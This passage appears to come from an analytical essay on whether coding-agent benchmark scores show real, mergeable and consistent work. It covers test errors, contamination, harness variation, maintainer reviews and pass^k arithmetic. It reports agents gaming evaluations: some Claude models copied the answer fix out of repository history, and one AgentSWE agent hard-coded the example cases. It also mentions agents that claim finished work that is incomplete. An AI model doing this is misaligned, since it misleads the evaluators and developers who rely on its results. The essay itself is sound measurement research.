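The flattening is most harmful when success rates are high, as they should be on routine tasks. When a model's true success rate rises from 90% to 99%, its measured failure rate on this benchmark falls only from 27% to 21%. An ordinary automated test suite with errors this large is nearly useless for telling whether a model fails at one easy task in ten or one in a hundred.

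Datacurve's 24% and 8.5% are shares of all runs, so they need converting before they go into the formula, where r is a share of the correct solutions and f is a share of the wrong ones. Suppose the agents in its sample passed 50% of their runs. Then 65.5% of the runs were really correct (50 − 8.5 + 24). The false-reject rate r would be 24 / 65.5, or about 37%, and f would be 8.5 / 34.5, or about 25%. Putting 24% and 8.5% straight into the formula would give a true success rate of 61% instead of 65.5%.

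The same mistake gives impossible results for high scores, and would "correct" Fable 5's 80.3% on Pro to 106%. Converting the denominators doesn't fix the calculation either, because false rejects can't make up 24% of a model's runs when it fails only 19.7% of them. The error rates that Datacurve measured on a mixed group of models in May don't apply to the model that led the benchmark in June. An evaluator would have to measure the rates again for each model, and they may well drift as models change.

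### Broken tasks that models passed anyway

Fable 5's score of 80.3% is also odd because it is higher than the share of Pro's tasks thought to be sound, which is about 70%. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score that high. The score is equivalent to passing 587 of the 731 tasks. By the agent-assisted count, 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones. By the engineers' count, 482 are sound, so at least 105 were.

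Some of these would be tasks with tests that check too little, which are broken but easy to pass. There aren't enough of them to account for everything, though. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks by one count and 69 by the other, which leaves at least 26 or 36 broken tasks that the model passed in some other way. (Engineers often found more than one fault in a task, so weak tests could explain a few more.)

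The result on Verified is even harder to explain. OpenAI described 82 faulty tasks in Verified as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human. Yet R&D World lists Fable 5 at 95.0%, or 475 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones.

An agent that reads the surrounding code and follows the project's habits can sometimes pass by guessing the function name the original contributor chose. This is a real and useful skill, though a developer who asked for working diagrams wouldn't care about the name. An agent could also pass because it had seen the fix before. In both cases, r falls as models change, and the score rises even if their solutions are correct no more often. With a true success rate of 80% and f at 5%, a fall in r from 30% to 10% would raise the observed score from 57% to 73%.

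### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's problems or solutions appear in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid for SWE-bench because the code, issues and fixes are public and widely discussed. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned this parameter in its written reasoning and linked it to about the right version of Django.

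To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to vary its questions and draw out anything the other model had memorized. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared. In the worst cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and researchers manually reviewed the examples they published.

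All three models reproduced details from at least some tasks. Given a short excerpt from an issue, GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch, including a new condition on the username and password. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the four lines that another fix had changed and quoted the comment above them word for word. Given little more than the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the two-character fix to Django's username check, including the line numbers.

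So when a model fixes the username bug on SWE-bench, it may understand what a dollar sign matches in a Python regular expression, or it may remember the patch, and a pass doesn't show which. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so its probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer to measuring the effect. They first tested four smaller or older models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for memory of the tasks. Human experts described each issue to the model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and checked whether its replies contained details they hadn't yet supplied. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual patch or tests. The 65% figure probably overstates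 how often the models had memorized answers, because it includes cases where a model named only the right file, which it might have done from general knowledge of a famous project.

The researchers then disguised the repositories with software that reworded the issue and renamed files, functions and classes (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`). The software also reordered definitions within files and rewrote the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. The researchers ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

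With all of these changes, pass@1 on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model. Renaming lowered scores the most. The agents also took more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps went to navigating the code. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new GitHub issues, using only issues from after the models' release. The agents again took extra steps, but pass@1 held up. The drop on Verified therefore seems to come more from lost familiarity with the code than from added difficulty.

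Some of that familiarity is legitimate, because a model that knows Django well is more useful to anyone who works on Django. But the score overstates how well a model would do on a company's own code, which no model has read. Six to fourteen points is a reasonable first estimate of the overstatement, at least for models like these four.

Contamination can also make scores rise when ability hasn't, which a constant grading error can't do. For example, a model might solve 50% of unfamiliar tasks and 95% of tasks whose fixes it has memorized. If it has memorized none of a benchmark, it scores 50%. If its successor has the same ability but has memorized 40% of the tasks, the successor scores 68%. Developers using the successor on private code would see no improvement, despite the 18-point gain on the benchmark.

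It is unclear how much of the rise in scores came about this way. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of it by testing whether the ten best systems on the Verified leaderboard did better on older pull requests, and found no detectable effect of age. This is weak evidence against contamination, though, because all SWE-bench tasks date from 2023 or earlier, so models released in 2025 could have trained on any of them.

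Memorization seems to explain less of the scores on Pro. OpenAI's February probe found far fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. Contamination would need to have several times the effect that Chen and colleagues measured on Verified to explain most of the 57-point rise in Pro's best score.

### Answers left in the repository

Models can also look up an answer during the test instead of remembering it. Pro's containers included each project's full code history, which contained the human-written fix. VentureBeat reports that, in Datacurve's audit, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each retrieved the fix from this history in more than 12% of the runs reviewed. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this, and Gemini models did it in about 1% of runs.

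With about 90 reviewed runs per model, 12% is only about 11 runs, and Claude might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Still, lookups at this rate could add up to 12 points to the scores of one company's models and nothing to another's. They have little bearing on a developer's daily work, where the history can't contain the fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet, and searching it for clues is sensible. The flaw is in the benchmark, and it is easy to correct by giving agents only the starting version of the code, as DeepSWE does.

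### Newly written tasks and private code

The obvious way to avoid contamination is to test models on tasks whose answers were never public. For this reason, Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks in DeepSWE from scratch. The tasks are set in 91 open-source projects, but Datacurve never submitted the solutions to those projects. The graders check how the program behaves, so that any working design should pass.

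When DeepSWE came out in May 2026, VentureBeat reported scores of 70% for GPT-5.5, 54% for Claude Opus 4.7 and zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had scored 39% on Pro. Haiku's drop could mean that its Pro score came from memory, or only that DeepSWE's tasks were too large for it. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, against 120 for Pro. GPT-5.5 scored higher on DeepSWE than the 58.6% The Decoder later reported for it on Pro, so it could complete larger tasks without whatever help memory gave it on Pro.

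*Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) ran each of DeepSWE's 113 reference solutions through the benchmark's own grader. All of them failed at first because Kim's machine lacked software that the grader needed. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when rerun individually. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks, unreliable tests or changes in the environment caused the failures. If those four tasks reject every solution, they lower every model's score by 3.5 points, a small error compared with Pro's. Kim also confirmed that one task was original, and noted that nobody had published such a check for the other 112. Harbor's *DeepSWE* page now offers version 1.1, so the four failures may apply only to the original release.

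These tasks are also far from routine, since few developers would call a 668-line change a small job. DeepSWE is a good test of whether models can do substantial new work without knowing the answer, but it is much less useful for understanding why an agent might botch a five-line fix. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis has replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its indices.

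Private code is closer to what many developers work on. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 are held back and 276 come from the private code of startups. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, about a fifth lower. GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%, about a third lower. The private tasks may simply be harder, and both models are now old, but the drops are consistent with the complaint.

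In the newest result, from September 2026, the best agent failed in about 61% of its runs on Real-SWE, a benchmark of company code. Specific Labs describes one of the tasks, which is to repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others need a tax amount from an outside service based on the buyer's address, and others collect no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax whichever business they buy from. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the rejection but still send the invoice, and after payment it must file the sale with the service. Specific Labs calls its instructions slightly underspecified and leaves agents to find the remaining details in the code and connected tools.

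An agent that fails 61% of the time on work like this could still fail very rarely on small jobs. The 61% figure is also imprecise, because eight runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 80 runs across ten tasks provide much less information than 80 independent runs would. The margin of error around the best agent's 38.8% success rate would be about 11 points either way if the runs were fully independent, and about 30 points if all eight runs at each task always had the same result.

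Real-SWE offers tentative evidence that models are improving on code they are unlikely to have memorized. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 13 of its 80 runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 27. But the 14 extra successes are fewer than the total number of runs on two tasks, so a couple of tasks that happened to suit Astra could account for the whole gain.

### How much the harness changes a score

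Even with sound tests and unseen tasks, the same model can get very different scores. Liu and colleagues collected the public results for Verified and grouped them by model and harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine harnesses and resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. For models that appeared with at least two harnesses, the median range was 15.6 points, which is larger than the 11-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on Pro.

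These comparisons are observational. Teams submitted their results on different dates between 2023 and 2025, and some put more work than others into fitting the harness to the model. When the same team resubmitted the same model and harness, the results differed by a median of 5.4 points. In one case, three such submissions resolved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, presumably because the team had improved its harness without changing the name. So 15.6 points is a rough guide to how much real systems differ, and it probably overstates what a developer would gain or lose by switching harness on a given day.

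A harness that suits one model may also hold another back. Two of the pairs of harnesses that Liu and colleagues compared changed order when the model changed, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for the harness. Datacurve says that its simple harness matches or beats the ones that model companies supply, but Kim notes that this claim is based on ten tasks with one run each, which is too few to show much.

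The machine that runs a test can also affect the result, particularly when the test measures speed. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen and Sun (2026) took three benchmarks that test whether agents can make code run faster, and reran the human reference solutions on different machines. The solutions met the benchmark's own standard in every run for 411 of 498 tasks on SWE-fficiency, but for only 39 of 102 on GSO and 11 of 140 on SWE-Perf. Many of the SWE-Perf solutions hardly changed the running time, so small variations between machines could decide whether they met the standard.

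Companies rarely hold all this constant when they announce a model. In one week of September 2026, four of them published DeepSWE scores: 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced these scores and found that the companies' tables mixed their own runs with scores copied from public leaderboards and from each other's announcements. A company may tune the harness for its new model and compare its score with a rival's older result at a lower effort setting. On AutomationBench, another test of agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model.

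## Passing tests and delivering acceptable, finished work

If a benchmark's tests are sound, the model has never seen the answers, and the harness is the one developers use, a pass shows that the agent's change works. But the person who asked for the change usually also wants it to fit the rest of the project and cover the whole request. End-to-end success means completing the whole task well enough that this person would accept and use the result. Agents achieve this less often than they pass tests, and the difference depends heavily on the kind of work.

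### Five standards for one small fix

Pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data, can save a table as a file for Stata, a statistics program. Stata files can't hold complex numbers, so pandas should raise an error when a user tries to save a column of them. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deleted the code that raises this error and used the resulting bug as a task for agents. One test checks that pandas raises an error, and another checks that the error message names the unsupported type, so that users can tell what to fix.

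The table adds some invented details to this example to show how a fix can meet one standard and fail the next.

| Standard the work has met | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent submits a change | Pandas still accepts the column, so the tests fail |
| The change passes the tests | The error message doesn't name the type, as the project requires |
| The change meets the project's constraints | The message is right, but the agent rewrote the whole function to produce it, and a maintainer wants a smaller change |
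| A maintainer would merge the change | The developer had also asked for a list of unsupported types in the documentation, and the agent left it out |
| The work completes the assignment | Nothing that matters to the person who asked |

On a small bug, the last two standards are nearly the same because merging the fix usually finishes the job, but on a large project an agent may deliver ten good changes and omit an eleventh that the job requires. Work can also meet a later standard and fail an earlier one, as when a maintainer is happy with a fix that a faulty test rejects. Someone writing a script for personal use may not care about a maintainer's standards at all.

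### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether projects would accept agents' work. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues, along with 47 of the original human patches. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

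The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would in ordinary review. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. Some conditions favoured the agents, since METR removed debugging files the agents had left behind and asked the maintainers not to insist on new tests. The review was less realistic in other ways, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks. METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection. To check that assumption, it had maintainers look at 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and they found valid work on only one issue.

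The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. On average they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points. METR therefore treats 68% as the human baseline and divides each model's merge rate by it.

METR's published gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and maintainers accepted the patches for about 23%. METR reports this gap as 34.9 points. But if maintainers reject about a third of good work, 23 acceptances per hundred issues suggest about 34 patches of mergeable quality (23 / 0.68). After this adjustment, METR puts the gap at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

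That standard error is too small because it treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches. But the gap would disappear only if the true rate for human patches were about 40%, which is hard to believe. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The share they would not merge, based on these averages, is about four in ten after the adjustment and six in ten before it.

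Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real bugs. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of these problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

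This study is more relevant to routine tasks than most. The human fixes in its sample change about 17 lines on average. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, lists 455 of the 500 Verified tasks as taking a person less than an hour, including 194 that take less than 15 minutes. METR also used such estimates to calculate time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The 8-minute figure shouldn't be taken literally, because most Verified tasks are of similar length and the same reviewers rejected a third of the human patches. But the study suggests that agents of that time often failed to produce acceptable work on small changes, at least in projects with demanding maintainers.

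Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and it varies with the models and projects included. Among models that were state of the art at release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero or negative. On scikit-learn alone, merge rates appeared to rise faster than test scores.

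The share of agents' work that maintainers would accept is also rising, though by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the share that passes the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 30 of the 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released some 15 months later, passed on about 63, a gain larger than the lag over that period. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstate how much of an agent's work maintainers would accept, but not that agents have stopped improving.

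METR also does not call the gap a limit on what models can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback from reviewers, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches in response to it. METR used only one harness and thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

### Newer models

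Test scores on these tasks have since approached 100%. Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 passes 98% of the Verified tasks that take less than 15 minutes and 97% of those that take up to an hour. Memorized fixes may account for some of that, but the tests now catch so few failures that Verified can no longer show much about whether newer models' small changes are acceptable.

Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI, is the closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with newer models. Its "basic" pass rate counts solutions that pass tests of the program's behaviour, and its "tasteful" pass rate also takes account of whether the code is bloated or departs from the project's practices. Two language models judge the quality, and Snorkel reports that they agree well with human experts. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports a basic rate of 62.1% and a tasteful rate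 of 34.7% for Claude Opus 5.

That gap is 27 points, and the comparable METR figure is the unadjusted 35 points, because Ehrenberg gives no human baseline. The smaller gap may mean that newer models do somewhat better, but the judges and tasks are too different to be sure. Senior SWE-Bench is also meant to be harder than most work developers call routine.

Ehrenberg reports that Opus 5's basic rate was 40% higher than its predecessor Claude Opus 4.8's, which implies a rise of about 18 points. The tasteful rate rose by only 4 points, from 30.5% to 34.7%. A developer who switched would have received many more changes that worked but only a few more that were ready to keep. This comparison covers one pair of models at different effort settings, so it can't settle the question METR's data left open, but it is consistent with METR's tentative finding.

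Task size also matters. In an earlier study, METR (2025) reviewed an agent's code for 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. The agent's code often worked but couldn't easily be used without changes, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

### Requirements from code review

Maintainers' judgments are slow and somewhat subjective, so He and colleagues instead turned the requirements that come up in code review into tests. One requirement came from Pydantic, a library for checking data, where a contributor had added an option to leave out certain extra fields when saving. The feature worked but changed a public format that other people's programs might depend on, so a reviewer suggested adding a new parameter instead. Both versions would pass a test of the feature, but the first would fail a test of compatibility.

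The researchers took requirements like this from real reviews and used AI to build similar situations in other projects, each with a planted bug. The result was 303 tasks in 75 Python projects. Every task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement. The agents received the bug report along with the requirement in plain words.

Four models produced 644 patches that passed the tests for the bug fix, but 221 of these (34%) broke the requirement. GPT-5.5, the best of the four, broke it in 67 of its 227 passing patches (30%). It did worst on requirements to release resources properly and to apply a fix beyond the reported case, meeting fewer than two-thirds of each kind. It met 82% of requirements to distinguish a missing value from an empty one.

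These are single bugs, so they are closer to routine work than to large projects. But the 34% doesn't estimate how often agents break requirements on ordinary tasks, because He and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural fix could pass the first set of tests and fail the second. They also excluded requests about naming and formatting, which probably account for many of the complaints about code quality in METR's study. SWE-Gate is better evidence that agents often overlook an explicit instruction while fixing a bug than of how often developers run into the problem.

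### Large assignments

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan et al., 2026) placed agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments starts with a short handover note. The agent has to find the rest of the requirements by asking colleagues and reading company records, then resolve any contradictions and write the code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

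*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports results for 101 difficult assignments. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, and the requirements for a typical assignment are spread among six colleagues. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, and no other model completed more than one.

Opus 5.5 sent about 93% of its first questions to the right person, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Another language model played the colleagues, so these figures may not carry over to human ones. A developer who assigns a small job in a familiar file would rarely run into this problem, but the maintainer with the duplicate reminder emails would, because someone knew the missing fact but had not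 written it down.

The tasks in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) are harder still. Coding agents had to build, extend or tune other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the building and extending tasks, the coding agent could test its work on two example cases while it worked. The researchers then ran the finished product on six hidden cases, which covered parts of the written requirements that the examples didn't.

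Eleven of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, which a language model graded with partial credit. One of the eleven had written the two examples into its code. Reading the code would have done little to reveal these failures, because a language model reviewing code quality gave products that scored zero on the hidden cases almost the same marks as the rest (44.2 against 45.8).

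AgentSWE has only 25 tasks, and building a theorem-proving agent is not routine work. However, something similar could happen on small jobs. If a developer checks an agent's work only on the one example input in the request, a change that handles only that input will look finished.

### Why completion rates are so low

Part of the drop from 63% to 8% on SWE-CoWork comes from the scoring. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, so the probabilities of meeting each requirement multiply together, as they do for the steps of a run. An agent that independently meets each requirement 95% of the time will complete 90% of assignments with two requirements but only 36% of those with twenty.

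A second experiment on SWE-CoWork shows that the independence assumption is too simple. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.9% on tests and 7.9% on assignments are about what we would expect if each assignment had five or six equally difficult, independent requirements. When the researchers supplied complete requirements at the start, Astra's test score rose to nearly 79%. By the same arithmetic, its completion rate should have risen to about 27%, but it still completed only 8 assignments. Presumably most assignments contain something that the agent can't do even with complete requirements, and the additional tests it passed were in assignments that it still failed.

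Many failed attempts are close to passing. *SWE-Residual* (2026) examines 165 unfinished states that agents had left on DeepSWE tasks. In 88 of them, only one to three tests were still failing, and in 147, every test that had passed at the start still passed. A lot of work may remain even when few tests fail, because a single test can cover the main feature.

The effect also appears in more ordinary commercial programming. The payments company Stripe tested 14 pairings of a model and a harness, using current models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 69 jobs such as building a checkout page or charging customers by usage. *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) reports an average score of 78.1%, which drops to 29.4% when a run must meet every necessary criterion to pass. The jobs are bigger than a five-line fix, but many web developers would consider them routine.

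Stripe chose the criteria and has an interest in steering developers towards its newer interfaces, so some of the failing runs may have produced payment pages that worked well enough. But a checkout that takes payments correctly but mishandles cancelled subscriptions isn't 80% as useful as a complete one, because the shop can't safely put it online.

The value of partial work depends on whether the developer can see what is missing. An agent that delivers nine of ten features and reports that the tenth is missing saves the developer a lot of time. If it reports that everything is done, the developer has to check all ten. All-or-nothing scoring counts both outcomes as failures. It is the right measure of whether a developer can hand over a task completely, but it can understate how useful agents are to people who expect to finish the work themselves.

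### Better instructions and one round of feedback

One could object that all these studies are unfair to agents. Human contributors know their project's conventions, ask about anything unclear and revise their work after review. If agents received better instructions and one round of comments, much of the gap might close.

Developers' instructions could be better. Lee (2026), in *RealSWE*, a benchmark unrelated to Specific Labs' Real-SWE, compared real requests to coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. About 88% of the real requests stated a problem and little else, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Rewriting benchmark tasks to resemble real requests lowered success rates by an average of 6.4 points across seven models. Stating the desired behaviour and the reason for the request helped significantly, but steps for reproducing the bug had no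 measurable benefit, perhaps because the agents could work them out for themselves.

SWE-Gate is a more direct test, because He and colleagues ran every task both with and without telling the agents about the extra requirement. Without being told, GPT-5.5 fixed the bug in 75.6% of tasks, and both fixed the bug and met the requirement in 41.3%, a gap of 34 points. When the instructions included the requirement, those figures were 74.9% and 52.8%, a gap of 22 points. So the instruction closed about a third of the gap.

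The weaker models gained less, between 1 and 5 points on the combined standard. They also fixed fewer bugs when given the extra requirement. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate at fixing bugs fell from 71.6% to 61.7%. Since each model attempted each task only once under each condition, small differences may be chance. But a drop this large suggests that a longer list of instructions doesn't always help.

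Stripe's results are similar. Its plugin gives agents up-to-date guidance on Stripe's products, and all 14 pairs scored higher with it. The average share of runs that met every necessary criterion rose from about 25% to 33%. Fable 5.2 gained more than most, going from 28.4% to 43.2%, but more than half of its runs still failed.

Missing information explains even less of the failures on the largest assignments. On SWE-CoWork, giving agents complete requirements did not increase the number of tasks they completed. Cornelißen reports that 56% of Opus 5.5's failed tests that could be matched to a requirement failed in the coding stage, even though the agent already knew the requirement. In AgentSWE, giving the agent two example cases instead of none raised average scores by about 30 points on the two tasks that Wang and colleagues examined, but four cases were no better than two. Telling the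 agent to write more cases and test its product from end to end did not clearly raise average scores.

The case for feedback is harder to judge, because none of these studies gave a patch back to the agent with a maintainer's comments. One round of comments would plausibly make many of the small patches that METR's maintainers rejected acceptable. An agent could easily act on "Make this shorter and use the existing helper function" or "name the unsupported type in the error message", but it may need to start again if it has misunderstood the problem. If most rejections concern quality, as they increasingly did for Anthropic's models, METR is probably right that much of the gap on small changes could be closed.

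AgentSWE gives a reason to doubt that feedback is enough on harder work. Its agents could submit their product several times and received a summary of what had gone wrong on the example cases. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro extended an existing product, the final version still broke a requirement on the hidden cases that the feedback had named. This was automated feedback to one model on difficult tasks, so a maintainer's comment on a 17-line patch might work much better.

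A round of feedback also takes effort that the agent's final success rate doesn't include. In the pandas example, typing the comment about the error message takes a few seconds, but the reviewer first has to read the change, know the project's rule and notice that the type is missing. That effort may be minor if the agent has done a day's work on a large project, but it matters much more for a fix that the developer could have written in fifteen minutes.

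## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A consistent agent's work takes less effort to check, because a developer can learn which tasks it handles well and check the others more closely. But pass@1 is an average over runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent is consistent.

### Two measures of repeated runs

Two other measures help show how consistent an agent is: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Suppose Agent A succeeds in 80% of its runs at every task, while Agent B always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

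| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

Agent A's chance of five successes in a row is 0.8 to the power 5, or 33%. Its chance of five failures in a row is 0.2 to the power 5, or about one in 3,000.

Most developers would find Agent B easier to work with if the tasks it fails at have something recognizable in common. After a few weeks they might notice that it always mishandles time zones, for example, and do those jobs themselves. Agent A's next failure could come on any task, so a developer has to check all of its work equally carefully. Agent A is better only for someone with a quick and trustworthy way to check the result. That person can rerun a failed task until it works, which takes 1.25 runs on average, whereas rerunning Agent B's failures achieves nothing. Such a check exists for the Django username bug but not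 for the duplicate reminder emails.

Nobody knows an agent's true success rate on a task, so evaluators estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded. They can pick k of the n runs in C(n, k) different ways. C(c, k) of those groups contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. So for one task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of eight runs on a task, there are 56 possible groups of three runs. All three runs succeed in four of those groups, so pass^3 is 7%. All three fail in another four, and the other 52 groups include at least one success, so pass@3 is 93%.

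Raising the observed success rate to the power k makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, its true pass^3 is 12.5%. Evaluators who ran the task three times and cubed the observed success rate would get 25% on average, because cubing gives lucky streaks too much weight. The formula above gives 100% when all three runs succeed and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 12.5%.

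In both formulas, n must be the number of separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation that instead sets n to the number of tests applied to a single submission and c to the number that pass. A submission that passes four of its ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%, although neither completes its task. In a simulation with artificial agents, this mistake raised scores from 0–0.12 to 0.96–0.98.

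There is little evidence that this mistake is common. Jiang and colleagues found it in their own benchmark and name no other benchmark that has it, and the size of the inflation depends on how they generated their data. It can't explain high scores on SWE-bench, which counts each run as one success or one failure. Their proposed replacement, "reliability@k", is pass@k calculated correctly, so it doesn't measure how consistently an agent succeeds. Agent A would have a reliability@5 of 99.97% despite failing one attempt in five.

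### How much coding agents vary

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, has the best recent figures for coding. Its 284 tasks cover three kinds of work that SWE-bench leaves out: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Each agent attempted each task three times. The last column below is pass^3 divided by pass@1, which is the chance that two more runs would both succeed after a first success.

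| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 | Two more successes after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 37.4% | 24.3% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 25.2% | 13.9% | 55% |

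So even the best agents, after completing a task once, had about a one in three chance of failing at least once in two more tries. The figures also imply that GPT-5.4's pass@3, the share of tasks it completed at least once in three tries, was between roughly 51% and 72%. That is 1.7 to 2.5 times the share it completed every time. For Sonnet 4.6 the ratio is at least 2.8.

These agents are still closer to Agent B than to Agent A. If GPT-5.4 had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would be only 8%. If it always succeeded at some tasks and never at the others, its pass^3 would equal its pass@1 of 43.5%. Its actual pass^3 of 29.2% is closer to 43.5%, so its success depends more on the task than on chance, though chance still matters a good deal.

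Some of the inconsistency may come from the grading. A language model checks the work against a list of typically 10 to 17 requirements, and missing one essential requirement fails the run. In one task, the agent must explain why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding program, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database, reproduced the fault and traced it through four test replies, but failed because it never tested a reply that matches no contact. An agent could easily test that case in one run and miss it in the next, and the grader could also judge the same borderline answer differently at different times. Few developers would call this task routine, and inconsistency is probably less common on small fixes with a single obvious solution.

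Consistency on SWE Atlas has improved along with the headline score. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, pass@1 rose by 7.0 points and pass^3 by 6.3. From GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4, they rose by 6.1 and 4.9 points. In both cases, pass^3 grew slightly faster in relative terms. A better harness may not improve consistency in the same way. GPT-5.4 scored 5.5 points lower on pass@1 in a minimal harness than in Codex, but only 0.3 points lower on pass^3, a difference of about one task. Codex apparently helped the model succeed more often on tasks it already solved some of the time, but did not make it reliable on them.

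Differences between runs also make overall benchmark scores harder to compare. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two settings, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Two models a couple of points apart on a single run may therefore be equally good.

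### One task, 52 times

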